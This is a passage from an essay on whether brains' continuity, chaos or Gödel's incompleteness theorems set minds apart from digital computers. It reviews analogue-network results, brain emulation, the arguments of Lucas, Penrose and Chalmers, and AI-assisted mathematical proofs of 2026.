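which is less than two kilobytes. A hundred billion neurons, each with such a signal, would have a combined capacity of about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bits a second. That is a huge number, but a finite one, so the obstacle it presents to a digital machine is one of degree.

The finer differences are still physically there, as a defender of the objection can point out, and one of them might occasionally tip a neuron into firing. But the noise could as easily have tipped it the other way, so the rest of the brain can't rely on the difference. Brains can recover weak signals by averaging over many cells, which raises the limit but keeps it finite. A simulation doesn't have to copy the noise, because it can add random numbers with the same statistics, as Turing's computer did for π.

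### Networks with infinitely precise weights

The claim that continuous systems can do more than digital ones has a mathematically rigorous version. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs, which include neurons' outputs from the previous step, and produces an output between 0 and 1. The network receives and returns strings of 0s and 1s, so only its internal values are continuous.

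If all the weights are fractions, these networks have the same power as Turing machines. If the weights can be any real numbers, with infinite precision, the networks can answer every yes-or-no question about strings, including questions that no Turing machine can answer, given time that grows exponentially with the length of the input. A single suitable irrational weight is enough to give a network this extra power.

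A simplified version of the trick uses Turing's printing problem. If all the Turing machines are numbered, one decimal, perhaps beginning 0.01101, can hold the answers for all of them. Its nth digit is 1 if machine n ever prints a given symbol and 0 if it doesn't. A network with this number as a weight can multiply it by ten, read the digit in front of the decimal point, drop that digit and repeat until it reaches the nth digit, which is the answer for machine n. Siegelmann and Sontag use a more elaborate code, in which one weight describes an endless series of logic circuits and a network of roughly 1,000 neurons reads and runs them.

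The network does only simple arithmetic, and its extra power comes from the number. Balcazar (1997) explains that a finite amount of information can describe a Turing machine or a network with fractional weights, but not a network with infinitely precise real weights. No algorithm could generate the digits in the example above, and nobody has suggested how a brain might have come to contain them.

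Siegelmann and Sontag defend real-valued weights by comparing them with physical constants, such as the stiffness of a spring, which affect how a system behaves even if nobody can measure them exactly. But they say that over any finite time, one could replace these constants with fractions and observe the same qualitative behaviour. Only the long-term behaviour depends on the true values. Since people live for a finite time, the result loses most of its relevance to brains.

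Noise is an even bigger problem. To read the 20th digit of a weight, a network must keep errors below about one part in 10²⁰, but the signal in the previous calculation would let it read only two digits. Siegelmann and Sontag say that their networks tolerate small enough errors, but the more digits a network has to read, the smaller the errors must be.

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that if the noise stays at a fixed level, however low, the network is no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. This holds for any reasonable kind of analogue noise, even if the network is allowed to make mistakes, provided its chance of being right exceeds one half by some fixed margin. A finite automaton can tell whether a string of any length has an even number of 1s, but not whether it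 has as many 1s as 0s, because that requires an unlimited count. Giving the network more time or infinitely precise weights doesn't help. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons and mixtures of analogue and digital parts.

Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions...*, considered a worse kind of noise, which has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of moving the network's state almost anywhere. Networks with feedback then can't even reliably recognise whether a string begins with 0, because the noise might erase the memory of the first symbol at any step, and the string may be of any length.

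These theorems show that infinitely precise weights give no advantage over Turing machines once there is realistic noise. They don't show that brains are weaker than laptops. A laptop with a fixed memory is also a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states, and its parts are noisy too. It stays reliable for longer because its circuits keep pushing voltages back towards a clean 0 or 1.

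Siegelmann has continued to argue that brains go beyond Turing machines. Siegelmann (2003) notes that a neuron is about a million times slower than a silicon gate, so speed can't explain the brain's superiority, and says that digital models cannot handle the brain's analogue values and continuous timing. But the same passage describes about 10¹¹ neurons working in parallel, with around 10⁴ inputs each, which is an obvious alternative explanation. In *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, Siegelmann argues that Turing computation can do only what someone programmed it to do and cannot learn, whereas living things constantly adapt. Recalling a memory, for example, can alter it. The complaint about learning was fair for many programs but not for computation in general, since the rule that trains a neural network is itself an algorithm.

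Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) prove, without relying on infinitely precise weights, that a network whose connections change over time can compute more than a Turing machine, even if each change is a choice between two values. But they place no constraint on the changes, so the sequence of changes can be one that no algorithm could generate. The network then still depends on an infinite supply of uncomputable information, which it receives one piece at a time. If the changes follow a computable rule, as they do in ordinary training, the network can compute no more than a Turing machine. The outside world might supply an uncomputable sequence, but a digital computer with sensors could receive it too.

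### Chaos

Small differences can also matter because, in a chaotic system, they grow until they become large. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, and that discrete-state machines do not have this property. If brains are chaotic, any simulation that rounds its numbers will eventually diverge from the brain it copies.

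A one-line rule shows how fast this can happen. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Here are two sequences whose starting points differ by a thousandth:

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By the tenth step, neither sequence can be used to predict the other. More precision only delays this. The gap doubles at each step on average, so the results of a computer working to 16 decimal places bear no relation to the exact sequence after about 50 steps.

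But the two sequences behave alike in the long run. From almost any starting point, a third of the values fall below 0.25 and a third above 0.75. A computer that got every value wrong after step 50 could still get these proportions right, along with how often the sequence makes a large jump and what usually follows one. Climate models similarly describe typical winters decades ahead without forecasting the weather on any given day.

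A simulated brain might fail to predict what a particular person will say on a given day and still talk, reason and hesitate as that person typically does. It seems unfair to ask for more. If someone could run the same living brain twice from the same state, with different random jostling of its molecules, the two runs would also diverge, and nobody would conclude that the second brain had stopped thinking.

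Chaos makes a simulation harder to check, because comparing it with the original moment by moment is no longer useful. Even in a chaotic system, a simulation with the wrong rules may settle into the wrong typical behaviour, and adding random numbers won't correct that.

### The argument from simulation

The replies so far are defensive. There is also a positive argument that digital machines could do what brains do:

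1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical processes produce human behaviour.
2. A digital computer can approximate the relevant physics as closely as necessary.
3. A close enough approximation of those processes would produce the same kind of behaviour.

Therefore a digital computer could, in principle, behave as people do.

Descartes would have rejected the first premise because he thought reason belonged to an immaterial soul. Most critics in the current debate, including Landgrebe and Smith, accept the premise.

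The second premise is weaker than the physical Church–Turing thesis, since it concerns only warm, noisy tissue and not every possible physical system. The noise calculation supports it by showing that no neural signal needs infinitely many digits. Quantum effects could complicate this if thought depends on them, as Kauffman believes. A more ordinary difficulty is deciding what counts as "relevant". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists many things besides neurons and their connections that might be necessary, among them hormones, supporting cells called glia, and the diffusion of signalling molecules. Researchers don't know which of these a faithful model needs, so they can't yet say how detailed a sufficient approximation would be, but this isn't evidence that any of them is impossible to approximate.

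The third premise holds for typical behaviour but not for exact prediction, because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. It also assumes that the simulation has suitable inputs and outputs, since a simulated brain without a body or a world would probably not behave like a person.

Landgrebe and Smith would object that people will never obtain the equations or the starting state. They may be right, but then the obstacle is what people can find out, and the brain's continuity plays no special part. I think the simulation argument shows that continuity does not make brains and digital computers different in kind, at least in performance. It leaves open whether a simulated brain would understand anything.

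It also has little bearing on language models, which were not built by simulating a brain. Their makers have to show by other means that the models can do what people do.

### From one neuron to a fly

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs but may produce them differently. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. The researchers give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

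Even a single neuron is hard to copy. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would respond to many patterns of input. They needed networks of five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model neuron, one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that receptor.

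One real neuron, then, may do the work of a sizeable artificial network, so comparing brains with language models by counting neurons is misleading. This doesn't help the continuity objection, because a digital network reproduced the neuron's behaviour very closely. But the result is also weaker evidence against the objection than it looks, since the neuron it reproduced was itself a computer simulation. The experiment shows that one digital system can imitate another, but not how well either imitates a living cell.

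A model of the fruit fly brain published in 2024 went to the opposite extreme, with many neurons and very little detail. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In the model, incoming spikes raise or lower a neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. Every neuron has the same electrical constants. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. The model also did well on a circuit for grooming the antennae.

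This is direct evidence against the idea that a copy must preserve all of a brain's continuous detail, since Shiu and colleagues left out nearly all of it. However, feeding and grooming are simple behaviours and may depend on wiring more than most thinking does.

Other groups have since tried to give such models a body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by the company Eon Systems, in which a model of 139,255 fly neurons made a simulated body walk and groom. The model can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its connections. That is a serious gap in a copy of a brain, but it doesn't come from being digital, since training changes the connections in any artificial network.

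Larger brains mostly can't be emulated yet because scientists lack the data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The cost of mapping a brain's wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, but at that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost over $8 trillion. A wiring map also doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, and scientists can't yet work that out from structure alone. Some groups have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, but with highly simplified neurons. For mammal brains, the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of communication between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer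 than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026) describes a different approach, Stanford's Digital Brain Project. Researchers will record brain activity over five years while people perceive, remember, speak, move and make decisions, then train a model on the recordings, much as developers train language models on text. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful. Even if the model predicts brain activity well, it may be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, because it could learn to predict the recordings without using the same steps as the brain.

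## Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The simulation argument depends on the assumption that a digital computer could approximate everything in a brain that matters to behaviour. The best-known attack on computationalism is a mathematical argument that this assumption is false. Its starting point is a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and its conclusion is that mathematicians can recognise truths that no algorithm could. If that is right, no digital computer could match people even in performance.

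### A sentence about its own proof

A formal system has a set of symbols, rules for combining them into statements, some starting statements (the axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check a proof without understanding what the proof is about. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms concern whole numbers. One axiom is that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged.

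A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, so its proofs don't show that a statement is true. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove something false.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm could list. For every such system, there is an arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel himself assumed slightly more than consistency, and the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

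The proof begins by turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a code, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where 2, 3 and 5 are the first three primes and the exponents are the codes. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A whole proof gets a number in the same way, though an enormous one, so "this is a proof of that formula" becomes a claim about the factors of two numbers.

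Next, Gödel needed a sentence that refers to itself without using a word like "this". A device of the philosopher W. V. Quine's shows how to do it in English:

"Has no proof when it follows its own quotation" has no proof when it follows its own quotation.

The sentence describes a string of words formed by putting the quotation of a certain phrase in front of the phrase itself. The result is the same sentence. Gödel did this with numbers and got a statement G that is true exactly when G has no proof in the system.

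Suppose the system proved G. Then a proof of G would exist, and checking it takes only arithmetic, so the system would also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent system can't prove both, so it doesn't prove G, which makes G true. A sound system can't prove the negation of G either, since the negation is false.

Adding G as a new axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Most of the reasoning in the last paragraph also works inside the original system, which proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second theorem, and the argument about minds depends heavily on it.

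### The halting problem

Turing reached a similar result by way of machines. The halting problem, a close relative of his printing problem, is to find an algorithm that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Anyone who had such an algorithm could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of a program and works out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D then loops forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When D runs on its own text, it stops if the algorithm's answer is that it won't, and runs forever if the answer is that it will. So the algorithm gets at least one case wrong.

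For any sound formal system that can express facts about programs, we can write a program P that searches the system's proofs in order for a proof that P never stops. If P finds one, it stops. But then the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do, so P never finds such a proof and runs forever. The system is therefore incomplete, because it can't prove that P runs forever, yet people who follow the reasoning seem able to see that it does.

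### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the most of that difference in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person's mind is a machine, then the arithmetical statements the person can establish are the ones that some formal system F proves.
2. F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic.
3. So F does not prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
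4. The person can see that G(F) is true.

Lucas presented the argument as a contest in which an opponent names a machine and Lucas finds the sentence it can't prove. He concluded that the person's mind is not that machine.

Turing had already replied to a simpler version of Lucas's argument in 1950. He pointed out that a person beats only one machine at a time this way, and that other machines might be cleverer than the one beaten. Lucas can fairly answer that he needs to beat only the machine that is supposed to be him.

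The fourth premise is harder to defend. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people can prove only "if F is consistent, then G(F)", which F can prove too. To prove G(F) itself, a person has to know that F is consistent. This seems easy for Peano arithmetic, but F is supposed to capture everything the person could ever establish about numbers. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that F might be as complex as a human brain, and sees no reason to think people could tell whether such a system was consistent if someone showed it to them.

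Lucas replied that nobody would seriously propose an inconsistent machine as a model of the mind, so his opponent has to affirm that the formal system F is consistent. But then Lucas learns this from his opponent, and a machine could accept the opponent's word too.

People's record of judging whether axioms are consistent isn't very impressive. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he thought were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, says that he has to "use trial and error". He is very confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, thinks the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent, and has no idea about some of the stronger axioms that set theorists study. Aaronson adds that Gödel's theorem doesn't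 prevent a program from using the same fallible process he uses to make these guesses.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing thought the weak point in the argument from Gödel's theorem was the assumption that the machine never makes an error. In a 1947 lecture, he said that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it can't also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but not how often a machine that sometimes guesses wrong will be right.

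If a program is allowed to change its answer, a very simple one can eventually settle on the right answer about whether any other program will stop. It first outputs "runs forever" and keeps the other program running. If that program ever stops, it changes its output to "stops". This does not solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, because no observer can always tell whether the current answer is final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each studied such trial-and-error procedures in 1965.

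Lucas held that human errors are more like breakdowns in a machine than part of its design. People who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves everything. This describes people well, but engineers can build machines that take things back too. The first premise then needs much more support, because such a machine's answers at any moment needn't be the theorems of one consistent system.

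Chalmers prefers not to base his case on human error. If human error were the argument's only flaw, people's ability to see the truth of Gödel sentences would depend on their being unsound, which he finds implausible. He is willing to grant that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they make mistakes when they use it.

### Which machine?

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a repaired version of Lucas's argument would prove that a person can't at once be a certain machine, know which machine it is, and know that it is sound. People might therefore be Turing machines without being able to find out which ones. That would be an odd limit on self-knowledge, but machines have the same limit, so it isn't a difference in kind between them and people.

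Chalmers argues that brain science would not remove the limit by working out which program a brain runs, because a person who learned about F from a brain scan would be using observations as well as F. There is no contradiction in F plus some observations establishing what F alone can't. A contradiction would arise only if people could discover their own program by pure reflection, and no one can do that.

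The logician Solomon Feferman questioned whether a mathematician corresponds to one fixed formal system. Mathematicians keep introducing new concepts, and they apply old principles to them without hesitation. By the principle of induction, for example, if 0 has some property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then all natural numbers have it. Mathematicians accept this for any property they can define, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Feferman suggested that people might follow a finite set of such open-ended rules without their theorems being those of any one formal system in a fixed language. He also warned that even if the theorems people can prove were exactly those of a formal system, it wouldn't follow that people find the proofs mechanically.

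This weakens Lucas's first premise, but it gives little support to the claim that computation differs in kind from human thought. Trained networks also acquire new concepts, from further training or from what users tell them, so an open-ended vocabulary is not unique to people.

### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He considered mathematicians as a community whose members can convince one another, and supposed that they all judge truth by the same algorithm. If they knew what it was and that it was sound, they could construct its Gödel sentence and see that it was true, which the algorithm could not do. So if they do share an algorithm, they must not know what it is or be unable to recognise it as sound. Penrose did not believe this, because mathematicians accept a proof only when they can break it into steps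 that are obviously right. He concluded that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, and looked for its source in undiscovered physics.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, thought Penrose had made a fairly elementary mistake. There is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate, since the tree of possible chess games has more branches than the universe has atoms. Yet chess programs regularly checkmate people, using algorithms for playing legal chess that don't guarantee a win. Similarly, even if there is no algorithm for recognising mathematical truth, mathematicians' brains might run an algorithm that is extremely good at it. Dennett supposed that it would really be an algorithm for staying alive, with mathematics as a by-product.

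Aaronson reports that in a 2016 debate Penrose proposed to drop Gödel's theorem and argue from evolution instead. Penrose argued that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape from a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which they later applied to mathematics. This account of evolution is plausible, but Penrose also needs the claim that general understanding can't be algorithmic, which is the point in dispute. Language models, which begin by learning to predict ordinary text, are at least a partial counterexample, though their developers also train them on mathematics directly.

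In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tries to address the possibility of unknowable algorithms. He argues that if F captured human reasoning, people could tell that it was sound by inspecting it, because they would see that its axioms were true and would hardly use rules of inference they found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers answers that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network, with no list of axioms to inspect. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules that give the same results, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. The LLaMa model from the Turing-test trials, for example, contains 405 billion numbers, and inspecting them would not reveal whether its reasoning was sound.

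The same book contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Suppose I know that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F together with the extra assumption "I am F". That assumption is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and I am now equivalent to F′, since I am F and know it.

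The contradiction is supposed to show that I could never know that I am F, whichever system F is. The argument avoids the earlier objections because it doesn't require anyone to inspect F or recognise it as sound. If it is right, even scientists could never discover which program people run.

Chalmers traces the trouble to the second step. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he shows that a reasoner who is certain of their own consistency gets into a contradiction without any assumption about machines. Write B(A) for "the reasoner can establish A beyond doubt". Suppose the reasoner knows basic arithmetic, can draw consequences, and can establish B(A) whenever they can establish A. Suppose they know all this about themselves. Suppose, finally, that they have established that they never establish a contradiction. Gödel's trick supplies a sentence G that is true exactly when B(G) is false.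 The reasoner can then argue as follows:

1. If B(G) were true, I could establish B(G), because I can always establish what I have established.
2. I could also establish that B(G) is false, because that follows from G.
3. So I would establish a contradiction, and I know that I never do.
4. Therefore B(G) is false.
5. But then G is true, and I have just established it.
6. So B(G) is true after all.

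No step in the argument mentions algorithms or formal systems, so an immaterial soul with these powers would face the same contradiction. The obvious assumption to give up is that reasoners can be certain of their own consistency. On this view, people may well be sound, but they can't know it beyond doubt. This is a strong reply because it shows that the contradiction Penrose used against machines arises for any reasoner who makes the same assumption.

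### What Gödel concluded

Gödel was not a computationalist, but he drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable, or both. An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that no human proof could ever settle.

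The argument concerns an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and paper and makes no mistakes. If no machine can produce all the arithmetical truths that this mathematician can prove, the first half holds. If some machine can, then that machine corresponds to a formal system with a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the mathematician can't prove. The mathematician can't disprove it either, because it is true, so the second half holds.

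Lucas concludes that the first half of the disjunction is true. To derive that from the disjunction, he would have to show that no problems are absolutely unsolvable. Gödel believed this because he had confidence in human reason, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He accepted that the mind might be equivalent to a machine that can't fully understand its own workings, which is close to what Benacerraf later argued.

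The philosopher Peter Koellner examined these arguments in two papers in 2018. He stated explicit principles about truth, knowledge and ideal provability, and found that Gödel's disjunction follows from them. With the usual notion of truth, which doesn't apply to sentences about truth itself, the principles neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Penrose's second argument needs a notion of truth that does apply to such sentences, and Koellner found that the argument fails in the theory he thought most suitable for that notion.

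The ideal mathematician also differs from real ones, who prove only finitely many theorems before they die. A machine could print any finite list of theorems. So even a proof of the first half would be about what people could do with unlimited time and memory, and it would not identify any problem that a living mathematician can solve and a computer can't.

### Omega

Stuart Kauffman (2015) appeals to a different uncomputable object in *Machines That Think?*, writing that results such as Chaitin's Omega show that the human mind "cannot be merely algorithmic".

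The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined the number Omega in the 1970s. The definition starts with a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, where no complete program is the start of another. A coin is tossed for each digit until a complete program appears. Omega is the probability that this produces a program that eventually stops. Each stopping program of n digits adds 1/2ⁿ to this probability. A real language has infinitely many stopping programs, but if the only ones were 00, 010 and 1110, Omega would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16, or 0.0111 in binary.

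No program can compute all of Omega's digits, because knowing them would make it possible to solve the halting problem. Someone who knew the first 20 binary digits could run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stop. Once the total reached the number given by those 20 digits, any program of up to 20 digits still running could never stop, because stopping would push the total above Omega.

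Kauffman's inference works only if people can do something with Omega that a program can't. People can define Omega and prove that no program computes it, but the proof is short, and computers can check proofs of this sort. The computer scientist Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's first theorem in 1986. No program can keep producing correct digits of Omega forever, but no person has shown any sign of being able to do that either. The mathematician Cristian Calude and two colleagues needed a computer to work out even the first 64 binary digits for one particular language in 2002.

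### The proofs of 2026

Until 2026, people who thought that mathematical discovery needed something beyond computation could point out that computers had discovered very little mathematics.

Many of the new proofs are formal. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking, and Lean is the most popular program for it.

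In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on up to three variables. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ attempts, and most researchers believed no algorithm could avoid exponential growth of this kind. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that avoids it. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

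OpenAI announced its own refutation in the same month. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, far too many for any computer to store. The algorithm will therefore never speed up a real calculation. But this makes it better evidence about insight, because discovering it required reasoning about problems of every size, and nobody could have done so by running programs and noticing a fast one.

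OpenAI's AI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of the theory of subatomic forces, exists as a mathematical object. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found the theorem first offered as a test a bit too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also criticised the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work it builds on.

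Since 1859, mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's conjecture about where the zeros of a certain function lie. If true, it would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Kit Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

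Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for one. Tao had also said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

### What the proofs count against

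The claim that mathematical discovery needs something beyond computation is separate from the logical claim that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences that no machine could prove.

The new results are strong evidence against the first claim. A blind search would never have found them, because there are far too many possible texts to try, as with the table of replies that Shannon and McCarthy imagined. A system that finds a long proof must have some way of telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, which is a large part of what people mean by insight. Trained networks do this by arithmetic on digital chips.

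The objection that the insight came from people has some force for the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic reports that an earlier Claude effort had failed to settle the hypothesis and produced a related result instead. The 3-SAT algorithm is a clearer case because no one helped the model find the algorithm's core. The model had learned from human mathematics, but so has every human mathematician, and people who hold that insight can't be computation need to explain how a computation learned it.

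Another objection is that a proof should give people understanding. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs they can grasp, share and check for themselves, and nobody can read 17 million lines of code. This is a reasonable complaint about the Riemann proof as it stood in its first weeks, but it doesn't apply to every AI proof. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, as Quanta Magazine reported in October in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Neither the length of the code nor its correctness can settle whether Claude understood what it was doing.

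AI mathematicians also make mistakes, as Turing thought intelligent machines would. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three came with Lean code.

None of this affects the logical claim. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a machine can in principle find any proof in a formal system. Lean's logic is such a system, so a program that went through all its possible proofs in order would reach the Riemann proof if it had unlimited time. So Lucas and Penrose never had to deny that a computer could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and their argument is consistent with everything that happened in 2026.

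The checking of the Riemann proof does illustrate how mathematicians come to trust a system. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people soon found several in Lean's checking programs. Some also worried about Lean's logic itself. Breitner built one of two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. But the Lean and Mathlib communities describe this guarantee as "relative to set theory". Gödel's second theorem would lead one to expect that qualification, since a guarantee of consistency has to rest on some assumptions. Mathematicians trust set theory largely because they have found no contradiction in its standard axioms in a century of heavy use. A machine could trust it for the same reason. To make Lucas's argument work, someone would have to show that people have a better way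 of knowing that a system is consistent, and that it works even for a system as complicated as their own minds.

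## Kauffman's answer to Descartes: a mind that is partly quantum

Penrose looked for the source of mathematical insight in undiscovered physics. Stuart Kauffman thinks that known quantum mechanics may already be enough, if the brain is partly quantum and partly classical. (Classical physics is the physics of Newton and his successors, in which things have definite positions and speeds.)

Kauffman's *Answering Descartes* (2016; first online in 2011), a chapter in a volume honouring Turing, traces the standard scientific picture of the mind to Turing and Bertrand Russell. In this picture, the mind is a vast network of logic gates made of neurons. Russell wanted to build knowledge by using logic to join simple true-or-false statements about experience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that idealised neurons could join statements in this way. A neuron that fires only when both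 its inputs are on computes "and", and one that fires when at least one input is on computes "or".

Kauffman writes that this view "could well be right, but is more likely to be wrong". He proposes instead what he calls a trans-Turing system. Its quantum side makes its behaviour undetermined, and its classical side keeps that behaviour from being merely random. He thinks that people could build such systems and that the brain may be one.

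The chapter relies on ideas that Kauffman explains more fully elsewhere. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Classical physics is causally closed: the present physical state of a brain is enough to fix the next one.
2. So in a purely classical brain, the mind has nothing to do.
3. Nothing in the past fixes the outcome of a quantum measurement.
4. Some systems move back and forth between quantum and classical behaviour, in what Kauffman calls the poised realm. A mind in such a system could affect the brain without pushing on it.
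5. A trans-Turing system, which uses the poised realm, is neither determined nor random, so it does not follow an algorithm.
6. The brain may be a trans-Turing system.

Kauffman makes the points about causal closure in *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) and again in *Beyond the Stalemate* (2014), which also describes the poised realm. The idea of trans-Turing systems comes from the chapter. Kauffman is cautious about all of these ideas. In the 2009 paper, he calls the quantum mind an improbable hypothesis that nobody has ruled out, and he labels the 2014 paper "Highly speculative" in a list of publications in Scientific American's *Scientific Seeker Stuart Kauffman on Free Will, God, ESP and Other Mysteries*.

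### Nothing for the mind to do

In 2014 Kauffman compared a classical brain to seven balls on a billiard table. Newton's laws, the edges of the table, and the positions and velocities of the balls determine everything that happens next. A mind could not redirect a ball, because the other balls and the table already account for every change of course. If neurons work this way, the mind is at best an epiphenomenon, something the brain produces that has no effects of its own.

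The obvious reply is that mental causes may be physical causes. If a decision to stand up is a pattern of activity in the brain, then the decision moves the legs because that activity does. Similarly, heat is the motion of molecules, and it can boil water even though that motion follows physical laws.

Kauffman considered this reply in 2009 and answered it with a remark by the philosopher Michael Silberstein that if the mental aspect is separated from the brain aspect, one can still ask how the first acts on the second. But anyone who thinks that the decision is the brain activity will refuse to separate them. Why brain activity feels like anything is a real puzzle, and Kauffman admits to making no progress on it. But it is a different question from how decisions move legs, which a classical account of the brain answers well.

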